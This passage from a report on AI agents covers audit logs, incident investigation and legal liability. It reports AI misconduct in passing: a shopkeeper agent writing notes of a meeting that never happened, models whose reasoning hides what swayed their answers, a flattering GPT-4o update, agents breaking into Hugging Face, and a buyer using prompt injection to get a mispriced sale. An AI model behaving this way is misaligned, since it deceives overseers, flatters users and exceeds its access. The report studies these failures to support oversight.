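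(1 − 1/20,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61.

If one case in 10,000 is dangerous, an agent that fails half of all dangerous cases has about a 61 per cent chance of a spotless record after 10,000 cases. On a power grid, the dangerous case may be a heatwave that occurs once in ten years, which a trial period is unlikely to include. Giving an agent more authority can also create new kinds of dangerous case. Once an agent is allowed to pay £5,000 without approval, fraudsters have more reason to manipulate it, so its record with £50 refunds is a poor guide to how it will handle larger payments.

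Companies can test rare cases deliberately, by replaying past emergencies or inventing attacks, which is much better than waiting for them to happen. They can then give an agent more autonomy for the kinds of action it has handled well, without extending it to others. But these tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. For the rest, the limit on an agent's autonomy has to depend on how much damage a failure could do, however good the agent's record is. For example, a cap on refunds per hour limits the loss even in a situation nobody has tested.

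## Records of what an agent did

When an agent causes harm, the company has to find the cause before it can decide whether to change the agent's limits, its data or the model. With a decision-support tool, an investigator can start by asking the person who acted. A clerk who cut off the wrong electricity customer can describe what the software recommended and why that seemed right. The clerk may misremember or make excuses, but the investigator can press for details. If an agent cut off the customer, there may be nobody to ask, because the employee who set it up may never have heard of that customer. Fixed-rule automation can also leave nobody to ask, but an engineer can read the rule.

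### What an investigator needs

The audit log is the main substitute for a witness. It records what the agent read, decided and did, and under whose authority. It should include the instruction, the data the agent read, the exact model version, the permissions in force, each tool call and its result, and any human approval.

Different records help to test different explanations of an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of incidents into three groups: how developers built and configured the system, the circumstances in which it ran, and errors in how the agent handled the task. A log of messages and tool calls can miss causes in the first group. In May 2025, for example, xAI's Grok chatbot brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations because of a change to its standing instructions that users'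 messages alone would not have shown.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to work out what a report on an attacked agent should contain. It proposes that the report include what the agent reads from and writes to its memory, and how it delegates work to other agents. The memory records matter because an attacker can plant a false note that does no harm until a much later task.

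### A wrongly disconnected customer

Suppose an electricity supplier lets an agent disconnect households through their smart meters when a bill is more than 90 days overdue. The policy exempts customers on a medical register, who depend on equipment such as a home dialysis machine. One morning the agent disconnects a customer who should have been exempt. The log reads:

| Time | Entry | Content |
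|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | Instruction | Disconnect accounts over 90 days overdue, except customers on the medical register (policy version 14) |
| 09:00:00 | Model | Name, exact version and settings |
| 09:00:00 | Permissions | Read billing records and the register; disconnect up to 20 meters a day |
| 09:02:10 | Tool call | Read the billing record for account 4471 |
| 09:02:11 | Result | £212 owed, 94 days overdue |
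| 09:02:14 | Tool call | Look up account 4471 in the medical register |
| 09:02:15 | Result | *Missing* |
| 09:02:19 | Human approval | None required |
| 09:02:20 | Tool call | Disconnect the meter for account 4471 |
| 09:02:24 | Result | Meter confirms disconnection |

The agent stayed within its permissions, no employee approved the disconnection, and the agent consulted the register. But the cause can't be determined without the register's reply. If the reply was "not listed", the agent followed the policy and the register was wrong. If it was "listed", the model ignored the exemption. If the lookup timed out, the model treated the lack of an answer as permission.

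The supplier needs to know whether the register was wrong or the model ignored it, because that determines which one to fix. The answer may also affect who bears the loss, for instance if a contractor maintains the register. Checking the register now doesn't settle the question, because an employee may have corrected it after the customer complained.

Ordinary code should write the log, because a model's own notes can be false. Anthropic's shopkeeper agent, for example, wrote notes about a meeting that never happened. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend running agents where they can't write to the logs, and having a person review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. Even an intact log can be misleading. In the procurement example these agencies give, the attacker's payments would look legitimate.

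### Why a replay may give a different result

An engineer can investigate why a protective relay tripped by feeding it the same current and expecting the same response. Repeating a request to an agent is less informative, because a language model usually chooses each word partly at random and may act differently on identical text. The circumstances may also have changed if, for example, the customer has since paid. *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* (Dvorackova, 2026) attributes the difficulty of reproducing AI systems' behaviour to this combination of unpredictable models and changing data, configurations and policies.

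A model can change while keeping its name. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes that had each looked beneficial had combined to cause the problem. Anyone who repeated an older request after that update was testing a different model from the one that first answered it.

Investigators can do better by rerunning the same model version on the recorded inputs with simulated tools. Suppose the electricity supplier establishes that the register was correct that morning, so either the model ignored the reply "listed" or the lookup timed out. Investigators run the case 200 times under each condition. The agent disconnects the customer once when the reply is "listed" and 150 times when the lookup times out.

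This seems to point to a timeout, but it also matters how often timeouts happen. If one lookup in 1,000 times out, the chances of a wrongful disconnection by each route are

ignored reply: 0.999 × 0.005 ≈ 0.0050
timeout: 0.001 × 0.75 ≈ 0.0008

so the model probably ignored a correct reply, with a probability of about 87 per cent. If one lookup in 100 times out, a timeout becomes the likelier cause, at about 60 per cent. A single failure in 200 runs is also a shaky basis for the estimate. The missing log entry would have settled the matter without any of these calculations.

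### What models leave out of their reasons

Investigators can also ask the agent why it acted, or read its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Neither the agent's explanation nor its chain of thought is a record of what it did. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models have no access to the internal processes that produce their outputs, and that asking for an explanation may change the decision.

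Researchers have tested how much the written reasoning leaves out by introducing something that could influence a model's answer and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured it. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and another model judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged that influence.

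The judge examined 10,276 such switches in 41,832 runs. The reasoning did not acknowledge the hint in 30 per cent of them. This rate ranged from 10 per cent for the most open model to 60 per cent for the least open, and it also varied with the hint.

| What the hint claimed | Switches | Reasoning did not acknowledge it |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 64.5% |
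| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 46.1% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer as correct | 1,531 | 30.1% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 22.3% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 20.6% |

The percentages depend heavily on the method. A 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which Young cites, found omissions in 75 per cent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 61 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Young found 25 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, probably because Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and possibly because the model had been updated. A second way of judging Young's data lowered the overall omission rate from 30 to 17 per cent.

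The answers that users see leave out more than the reasoning does. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. A company that stores only its agent's replies therefore loses much of the available evidence. Some developers provide only a summary of the reasoning, so the company may not be able to store the original.

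*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so tests of this kind may exaggerate the problem. This is a fair criticism of calling such reasoning "unfaithful", but it doesn't help investigators much. If a forged email influenced a payment and the reasoning never mentions it, investigators won't find the email by reading the reasoning.

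*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead tests whether a model's explanation helps others predict what it will do in a related case. On average the explanations helped, but about 7 per cent of those from leading models, and about 15 per cent of those from small ones, misled every predictor. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting four men die by doing nothing and killing four women by acting. It chose to do nothing, and explained that it avoided active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to act, killing the four men to save the four women.

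Most of these tests concern answers to questions, but *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) examined actions by having models play poker. The models nearly always made the move they had announced, departing from it in only 0.7 to 1.8 per cent of decisions. The announced move followed less reliably from the reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote down its estimated chance of winning, the rule it was following and its decision. In a third of the mistakes that Wang could analyse, the decision contradicted the model's own rule, almost always in favour of a more cautious move. In one hand, the rule required a raise, but the model only matched the bet because it considered its cards "marginal".

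Wang also found that when software extracted the announced move from free text, it reported mismatch rates of 22 to 26 per cent, mostly because it picked up moves the model had only considered. An audit log should therefore have a separate field for the decision. This makes it easier to check whether the agent did what it announced, but not whether it gave the real reason.

An agent's explanation of its action is most useful as a lead for investigators. If an electricity supplier's agent writes that it disconnected a customer for ignoring three reminders, investigators can check whether the agent opened those reminders. They can then rerun the case several times without the reminders to see whether the agent disconnects the customer less often.

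### What utilities can reconstruct

Utilities may lack even basic records of what their AI systems did. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), an October article in the trade publication Utility Dive, cites an expert who thinks most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. The article's summary does not name the expert or mention a survey or audit to support the claim, so it is better treated as one person's opinion than as a measurement.

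The article highlights two uses, forecasting demand and deciding which equipment to maintain first. Both mostly support human decisions, and a person who acts on a forecast can at least explain that choice. The same gap in the records would be more serious if an agent acted on the forecast instead. Wilden reports that outputs nobody can audit are already holding back wider use.

An earlier article in Utility Dive makes a similar claim about cyber security. In its illustrative example, a monitoring system flags 10,000 events a day and an AI tool reduces them to 500 alerts. According to the article, most utilities couldn't reconstruct why the tool dismissed the other 9,500. A log that contains only actions has no entry for a dismissed warning, even if the warning was the first sign of an attack, because dismissing it changes nothing on the network. Such a log would also have no entry when a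 refund agent wrongly refuses a customer.

*New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports that New York regulators are auditing utilities' use of AI, which may produce better evidence. An auditor could ask each utility to reconstruct 20 past actions chosen at random.

### The cost of keeping records

Storing an office agent's records costs little. If a request takes ten model calls and each involves 80 kilobytes of text, 10,000 requests a day produce 8 gigabytes. Much of that is the same policy repeated in every call, so the company can store the policy once and refer to it by version. Control systems produce far more data. If 500,000 home batteries each log 200 bytes every four seconds, they produce about 2.2 terabytes a day. An operator might keep all of it for a few weeks, then only the commands and unusual readings.

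Finding the relevant entries in an agent's logs is harder than storing them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that these logs are often repetitive and loosely structured, and that it can be hard to tell which agent made a mistake when records are scattered among several. They recommend a unified log of the exchanges between agents.

Detailed logs also contain personal data. The entries for account 4471 would reveal a debt and, if complete, a medical condition. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that incident reports can leak such data and that attackers may target the reporting systems. Deleting logs early reduces this risk but may destroy the evidence of a slow attack. They think even the six-month minimum that EU law sets for some systems may be too short. A supplier could keep the sequence of actions for years and store the personal details separately, with stricter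 access and earlier deletion. But if it deletes the register's reply, the log will have the same gap as the sample log.

Much of the evidence belongs to other companies. Reed and colleagues point out that knowledge of an AI system's risks is split among its suppliers, who often keep it confidential for commercial reasons. Some risks also arise only when the suppliers' products interact, so possibly no single supplier knows about them.

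Records kept by other companies can still fill a gap. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that both the deployer and the companies that provide an agent's tools keep logs. If a contractor runs the medical register, its server may have recorded the reply that the electricity supplier lost. Matching the two logs is easy if both contain the same request number. If they contain only times and the clocks differ by a few seconds, the contractor's entry could belong to another customer. The supplier should therefore secure access to such logs in the contract, before there is a dispute.

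Only the model's developer can answer some questions about an agent's behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then called for independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether the behaviour can be traced to particular training. A bank or utility that rents a model can't answer the last question itself, because it has no access to the model's training records.

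### What incident counts leave out

Public databases, such as the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, record incidents from many companies. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts an event as an incident if an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, such as injury, property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure. Its monitor also tracks hazards, which are events where harm was only plausible.

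These databases are useful for learning what kinds of failure occur. But reporting is voluntary and relies largely on public information, as Ezell and colleagues point out, so entries usually lack the agent's reasoning and other sensitive details needed to establish a cause. The databases also miss mistakes that companies correct quietly or that nobody notices. News coverage favours large failures, such as a deleted database, over small ones, such as a customer wrongly losing a £30 refund.

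Pustozerova and colleagues report that recorded incidents involving agents are increasing, but that documented attacks on AI systems in real use remain relatively few. They cite research suggesting that attackers still prefer cheaper methods such as phishing and stolen passwords. Poor records may also partly explain the low number, since a company that can't reconstruct what an agent did may never discover that someone manipulated the agent.

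A count of reports doesn't give a failure rate, because

reports = actions × failure rate × share of failures reported.

Aviation authorities can divide accidents by the number of flights, but no public source counts the actions of AI agents across companies, so a rise in reported failures does not by itself show that the failure rate has risen. Suppose agents carry out 10 million actions in one year, 20 per million fail harmfully, and a tenth of those failures are reported, which makes 20 reports. If agents carry out 100 million actions the next year and only 6 per million fail harmfully, reports triple to 60 with the same share reported, although the failure rate has fallen by 70 per cent. Reports would also triple if nothing changed except that journalists noticed three times as many failures.

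The databases also can't show whether agents are safer than the people and tools they replace. A clerk who disconnects the wrong household doesn't appear in an AI incident database. The electricity supplier could compare the two itself by taking random samples of disconnections by clerks and by the agent, and having the same reviewers check both samples against the policy and the medical register.

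## Legal responsibility for an agent's actions

Even after a company knows what its agent did, someone has to bear the loss. The best-known legal decision on who should bear it involves a chatbot that could only answer questions.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the website stating that passengers could not claim the reduction after travelling. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within a week. Air Canada refused to pay, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

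In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot.

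To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, carelessly gave misleading information, and caused a loss to a customer who reasonably relied on that information. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada cited its contract terms but never produced them. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

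Sookman (2024) describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149, as an incremental step from earlier Canadian law on pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in a message to other legal scholars, calls it a low-level decision that analyses the problem rather superficially. This criticism has some merit because Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so the tribunal could not consider how much testing would have been enough. The decision is better authority for the narrower point that a company cannot deny responsibility for what its software tells customers.

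English courts would probably agree. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published the statement *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. It doesn't bind the courts, but lawyers expect it to influence them. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce expects courts to treat a chatbot's words as the company's own if the company presents the chatbot as communicating with its authority. Courts are less likely to do so if the company clearly labels the answers as AI-generated and says that nobody reviews them.

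Such a warning is little use once a system can act. If an agent cancels a booking or cuts off a household's utilities, the customer hasn't relied on any statement, so the claim has to rest on breach of contract, negligence or a defective product. If the agent overpays a customer, the company is the one seeking repayment. The company may also want to get out of a bad deal the agent has agreed to.

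### Contracts an agent makes by mistake

UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body for international trade law, has published a model law on automated contracting, which has legal force only in countries that enact it. Under the model law, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed the system's actions. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the law attributes an action by the system to whoever uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected.

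An optional article limits this rule. The other party can't rely on the agent's action if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it.

If a wholesaler's agent misreads a price list and sells a £1,200 laptop for £12, the wholesaler can probably refuse to deliver, because any buyer should realise that the price is a mistake. A sale at £1,050 stands, because the buyer can reasonably take the price for a discount. The article also covers interference by outsiders, such as a buyer who obtains the £12 price through prompt injection and plainly knows that the wholesaler did not expect it.

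The first condition could become harder to meet as companies learn how often their agents fail. A wholesaler that knows from testing that its agent misprices one order in a thousand can hardly call mispricing unexpected. Under UNCITRAL's guide, however, the condition depends on what the company could have expected of the particular action, so the wholesaler could still argue that it had no reason to expect that price on that order.

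Singapore's courts took a stricter approach in *Quoine v B2C2*, a case about two fixed-rule programs. In April 2017 a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange left few orders on the market. The exchange's software then bought ether from the trading firm B2C2 on behalf of other customers, at about 250 times the market price. B2C2's program had offered that price, which its programmer had set as a fallback for when market data ran out. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

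The Court of Appeal upheld B2C2's claim in 2020, with one of five judges dissenting. Since a program can't know that the other side is making a mistake, the court asked what B2C2's programmer had known. It found that the programmer had not foreseen that anyone would trade at that price by mistake, so the contracts stood. UNCITRAL's optional article might have helped the losing traders, because under it a court would also consider what B2C2 ought to have known.

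The Singapore test is harder to apply to an agent that runs on a language model, because nobody writes its prices in advance. A court would have to decide whose knowledge counts: the employee who wrote the agent's instructions, the manager who approved the agent, or the developer's engineers. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on this but left the question to judges.

Businesses can reduce the uncertainty by agreeing beforehand how to treat mistakes. For example, they could let either side cancel within a day if a price differs from the list price by more than 30 per cent. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for handling mistakes in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. Consumers can rarely negotiate such terms.

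### Who knows the risks and who controls them

UNCITRAL's model law covers the two parties to a contract but not the companies that supplied the agent. Reed and colleagues see those suppliers as the main difficulty. Regulation requires a company to prevent certain harms, and assumes that the company can predict the risks of its own activities, control them, and explain any failure.

They argue that no single company has all the knowledge and control that autonomous AI requires. The developer knows the model's limitations but not how customers will use it. A firm that adapts the model for banks or utilities knows the sector but may lack the developer's technical skill. The bank or utility knows what it wants the agent to do but may be unaware of failures its suppliers have already found. Yet regulation makes the bank or utility almost entirely responsible for risks it cannot fully understand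 or control.

Regulation can give companies a reason not to monitor their agents closely, because monitoring produces evidence that regulators can use against them. A company that hardly monitors its agent can plausibly say it did not know what the agent was doing.

Employers are already responsible for people whose behavior they can't fully predict. If a clerk carelessly causes harm at work, the employer is usually liable even if it chose, trained and supervised the clerk well, because it profits from the work and decides what to delegate. A utility can also limit what an agent does without understanding the language model behind it. For example, ordinary code can stop the agent from disconnecting more than 20 homes a day, or any home on a medical register.

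Regulators have tended to agree with this reply, as one of Reed and colleagues' own examples shows. The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the fault lay in a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence, because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it.

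Reed and colleagues object that the law doesn't hold people absolutely responsible for their agents or machines, and that liability usually depends on what they could have foreseen and prevented. This is broadly true of machines, but it understates an employer's liability for employees. Their stronger point is that making the utility pay doesn't enable it to correct the model. The utility can limit the damage, but only the developer can retrain the model or disclose a fault it has kept confidential.

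Reed and colleagues would still hold the company that uses the agent primarily responsible, which narrows the disagreement, but they would also extend obligations to its suppliers. Regulators can require companies to obtain information, access and cooperation from suppliers through contracts, as Britain's financial regulator already does for outsourced computing. They could also regulate the largest AI suppliers directly, although foreign governments may object and national rules may conflict. Supervisors would also need live access to logs and test results, and perhaps the power to suspend an agent. Microsoft funded the research, but these proposals would mean more regulation for companies like Microsoft.

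Reed and colleagues also suggest judging an agent by whether it performs at least as well as a person would in the same situation. The result can differ depending on whether the test is applied to the agent's average performance or to an individual case. Suppose clerks wrongly disconnect 4 homes in 20,000 and an agent only 1 in 20,000. The agent is better on average. But if it disconnected that one home because a register lookup failed, and any competent clerk would have phoned to check, it did worse than a person would have in that situation. Liability normally depends on the individual case, and a surgeon with an excellent record is still liable for one careless operation. A regulator deciding whether to permit the agent has better reason to consider the average.

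### A wrongful disconnection in court

In the earlier example, an electricity supplier's agent cut off account 4471 although the customer was on the medical register. Suppose the supplier built the agent around a model rented from a developer. The power stays off for two days. The customer misses dialysis and needs hospital treatment, and £150 of food spoils. The customer's partner, who works at home and isn't named on the account, loses £900 in earnings.

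| Claim | What the household must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract, against the supplier | A promise, a breach of it, and the resulting loss | The partner isn't a party to the contract |
| Negligence, against the supplier | A duty of care, carelessness, and a foreseeable loss that it caused | The carelessness has to be a person's or the company's |
| Negligence, against the developer | The same | The developer may not have foreseen this use |
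| UK product liability, against a manufacturer | A defective product, and injury or damage to private property | Software supplied as a service probably isn't a product |
| EU product liability, against a manufacturer | A defect, damage, and a link between them, but no carelessness | The model may not be the defective part |

The customer's simplest claim is for breach of contract. If the supplier promised not to disconnect anyone on the register, the customer doesn't have to explain why the agent disconnected them. The supplier broke its promise whether the register was wrong, the model didn't act on it, or the lookup timed out. If the supplier promised only to take reasonable care, the cause does matter. The supplier's terms may limit what it pays, but English law doesn't let a business exclude liability for injuries caused by its negligence.

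Negligence is harder for the household to prove when an agent, rather than a clerk, disconnected the home. If a clerk had done it, the household would need to prove only the clerk's carelessness, and the supplier would have to pay under the rule of vicarious liability. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that this rule can't apply to an AI system, which is not a legal person and so can't itself be liable. The household therefore has to prove that people at the supplier were careless in how they chose, tested or limited the agent.

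That may not be difficult in this case. A few lines of code could have blocked every disconnection unless the register returned "not listed", and a reasonable supplier would probably have written them. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI system's autonomous acts, unless "acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Wrongful disconnection is a foreseeable mistake for an agent that disconnects people, even if nobody could have predicted how it would happen.

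Some organisations have a stricter duty. The taskforce's example is a hospital trust that uses an outside company's diagnostic tool. The trust could be liable for a fault in the tool even if the trust took every reasonable step to protect the patient, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. It is uncertain whether courts would treat an electricity supplier's duty to people on a medical register in the same way.

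The household must also prove what caused the loss, even though the supplier's log doesn't include the register's reply. A&O Shearman reports that a court can draw inferences, or treat the household's evidence more generously, if the supplier's failure to keep records contributed to the uncertainty. If carelessness by several companies combined to cause the harm, the household may only need to show that each made a material contribution.

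The partner probably cannot recover the £900. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), a contractor carelessly cut the cable supplying a factory with power. The factory's owner recovered the value of the metal spoiled by the power cut and the profit on it, but not the profits lost while the furnace stood idle. Under the same rule, the household would be compensated for its food and the customer for the injury, but no one would be compensated for earnings lost only because the power was off.

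The developer is harder to hold liable. The taskforce thinks the maker of a narrow tool may owe a duty of care if it should have known that errors were likely, hard to detect and harmful. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe one for uses it could not foresee. In this case, the supplier built the narrow tool itself.

Lawyers have drawn different conclusions about how greater autonomy affects liability. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* takes the statement to mean that developers are more likely to be liable the more their systems do without people. A&O Shearman note the taskforce's warning that, at higher levels of autonomy, courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable unless the law develops. Both readings are fair, because greater autonomy means that harm results more directly from the developer's choices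 but also makes it harder to show which choice was careless.

Claimants under UK product liability law don't have to prove carelessness, but the law generally covers AI only as part of a physical product. The smart meter is a physical product, but it worked correctly when it carried out the command to disconnect. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing how product liability applies to software.

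### New product liability rules in the European Union

An EU household would have another option under the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), which treats software as a product, including AI supplied as a cloud service. Member states must bring their laws into line by 9 December 2026. The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service from that date. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved this start a day earlier. An agent already in service generally stays under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies it.

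A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. A company that develops a product for its own use counts as its manufacturer, so the electricity supplier could be liable as the manufacturer of the agent, and the model's developer as the manufacturer of a component. The developer would argue that nobody is entitled to expect a general-purpose model to protect dialysis patients without a separate check. This argument is strong if the model misreads one register reply in 200, but weaker if the developer advertised the model for this work.

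The household still has to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the household's claim is plausible, a court can order the companies to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if they refuse. If the relevant record never existed, the household would need another presumption, which covers claims that are likely to be right but excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity.

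The directive covers injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so the partner would still not recover the £900. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, predicts that the wider scope will lead to more claims.

EU households must rely on national law for claims based on carelessness. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, the directive would have applied to fault-based claims involving AI systems of any risk level. It would have let courts order disclosure for high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The directive might have helped in cases that product liability doesn't cover, such as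 when an agent cancels a business customer's account because of a company's carelessness.

### Caps, exclusions and insurance

Once the supplier has paid the household, it may try to recover the money from the developer. Freshfields report that the taskforce expects companies in an AI supply chain to divide liability mainly through contracts, and those contracts usually contain liability limits.

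Suppose the supplier pays the developer £200,000 a year, and their contract caps any claim at one year's fees. An update to the model makes the agent treat failed lookups as permission to disconnect. It wrongly cuts off 20 homes a day for 20 days, at an average cost of £1,500 per home. The 400 disconnections cost £600,000, of which the supplier can recover at most £200,000. To recover anything, it must show that the developer broke the contract, and many AI vendors don't promise correct output. Who bears the cost would then depend on whether the tool or its access settings were to blame, as in the dispute between Amazon and unnamed employees over Kiro.

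A&O Shearman call the companies in this position the "squeezed middle" because they can't pass on all their liability to customers below them or developers above them. The EU directive doesn't remove the problem. The law firm Reed Smith points out that under the directive, companies can't use contracts to exclude or limit their liability to injured people, but they can still agree how to share the cost among themselves.

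Insurance may not cover the remaining loss. General liability policies typically cover injury and property damage, and cyber policies typically cover attacks and data breaches. The loss from an agent that wrongly refuses 10,000 refunds, without any attack, could fall outside both. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

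Insurers also have reason to be cautious because agents that share a model can all fail at once. If an insurer covers 100 companies whose agents use the same model, and each company has a 1 per cent chance of a £1 million claim in a year, the insurer would pay about £1 million a year on average but might owe £100 million in a single year.

### Who should pay

The case for making the deployer pay is that it chose to use the agent, set its permissions and can most easily limit the harm. It is also the company the customer knows. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, distinguishes people who voluntarily rely on an agent from outsiders it harms. The disconnected household is an outsider because it did not choose the agent. It can't protect itself by choosing a better one, but the supplier can.

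Supporters of developer liability argue that developers know more about their systems. The Future of Life Institute (2023) points out that developers know how they tested a system and what data they trained it on, and may not share this information. An essay in the magazine Noema adds that American negligence law holds developers liable only if they omit well-established precautions that would have prevented the harm, so they have little legal incentive to invent better ones.

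A policy brief by interface, a think tank, draws lessons from Britain's rules for self-driving cars. These rules hold the manufacturer or software developer responsible for how the car drives itself and free the person in the driving seat from criminal liability for it. But the developer of a general-purpose model, unlike the developer of a self-driving car, may not know what its product is being used for, such as controlling a utility's electricity meters.

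The case for shared liability is that different companies can prevent different failures. Reed and colleagues would allocate responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. However, an injured person could spend years establishing each company's share. The usual solution is to let that person claim the full amount from any liable company, which then recovers the other companies' shares from them. The EU directive does this for product liability.

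Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, and lawmakers could impose it on deployers, developers or both. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Liability Position Paper* (2022) argues for it mainly on the grounds that courts know less about the technology than developers do and can't easily decide how much care is enough. Claimants also wouldn't have to reconstruct a decision that even the supplier may be unable to explain. But if strict liability applied only to AI, a company would have a reason to keep using human clerks even if they made four times as many mistakes as the AI.

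A more modest reform would treat an agent's actions like an employee's. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), which discusses American law, says courts could plausibly extend employers' liability to AI agents that act for their designers or users. To make the supplier pay, the household would then have to show only that a clerk who did the same thing would have been careless. Replacing a clerk with software could no longer make a customer's claim harder to prove, and the supplier would not have to pay for mistakes that a careful clerk could also have made.

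Of the proposed liability rules, judging an agent's conduct against that of a reasonable person in the same job is the strongest for wrongful refunds and disconnections, where a clerk's conduct provides a familiar standard. It works less well for an AI system that makes dozens of adjustments a minute on a power grid, because no person could do that job. In such cases, strict liability for the operator is easier to justify, with a right to recover from the developer if a defect in the model caused the loss. However, if their contract caps that claim at a year's fees, the operator will bear most of a large loss and the developer will have less reason to correct the model.

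## What current rules require in each sector

Liability law determines who pays after an agent causes harm. Other rules set out what companies should do beforehand, such as keeping logs or telling customers that they are dealing with software. Some of these rules are laws enforced with fines. Much of the most specific advice on agents is guidance that a company can ignore without being fined, although a court may consider it when deciding whether the company was careful.

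Few binding rules mention agents. Most apply to a type of decision, such as refusing a loan, or a type of company, such as an electricity supplier, regardless of the technology used. One agent may therefore be subject to five laws while another is subject to hardly any.

### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the broadest binding law on AI. Its heaviest duties concern high-risk systems and fall on the deployer and the provider, which the Act defines as the company that puts an AI system on the market or into use under its own name. An electricity supplier that builds its own agent around a rented model is both provider and deployer. The model's developer has separate duties, such as supplying technical documentation.

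The EU AI Act doesn't define an agent. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue that agents still meet every part of the Act's definition of an AI system, and that a company's duties depend on what its agent does, not on how the agent works. A company whose agent summarises meetings has few duties under the Act, but it has many if the same agent screens job applicants. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, mentions "Agentic AI", but only in a list of codes for organisations that want to assess AI systems.

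An annex to the Act lists the high-risk uses. An ordinary customer service agent is not high-risk, because tracking parcels and paying refunds are not on the list. It would be high-risk if it assessed customers' creditworthiness or set the price of their health insurance. An agent that pays invoices is usually not high-risk either, but the Stockholm café's agent was doing a listed task when it screened applicants for a barista job.

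The list reflects how badly one wrong decision can hurt one person. That is a reasonable basis for leaving a shop that refunds £30 purchases out of the high-risk class, but it doesn't account for the number of wrong decisions. An agent that wrongly refuses 10,000 small refunds stays outside the class, however much its customers lose in total.

The annex also covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A fault in these systems can injure many people at once, including people who have never dealt with the company.

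### Safety components in infrastructure

The European Commission's draft guidelines (2026) explain how it would classify such systems. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

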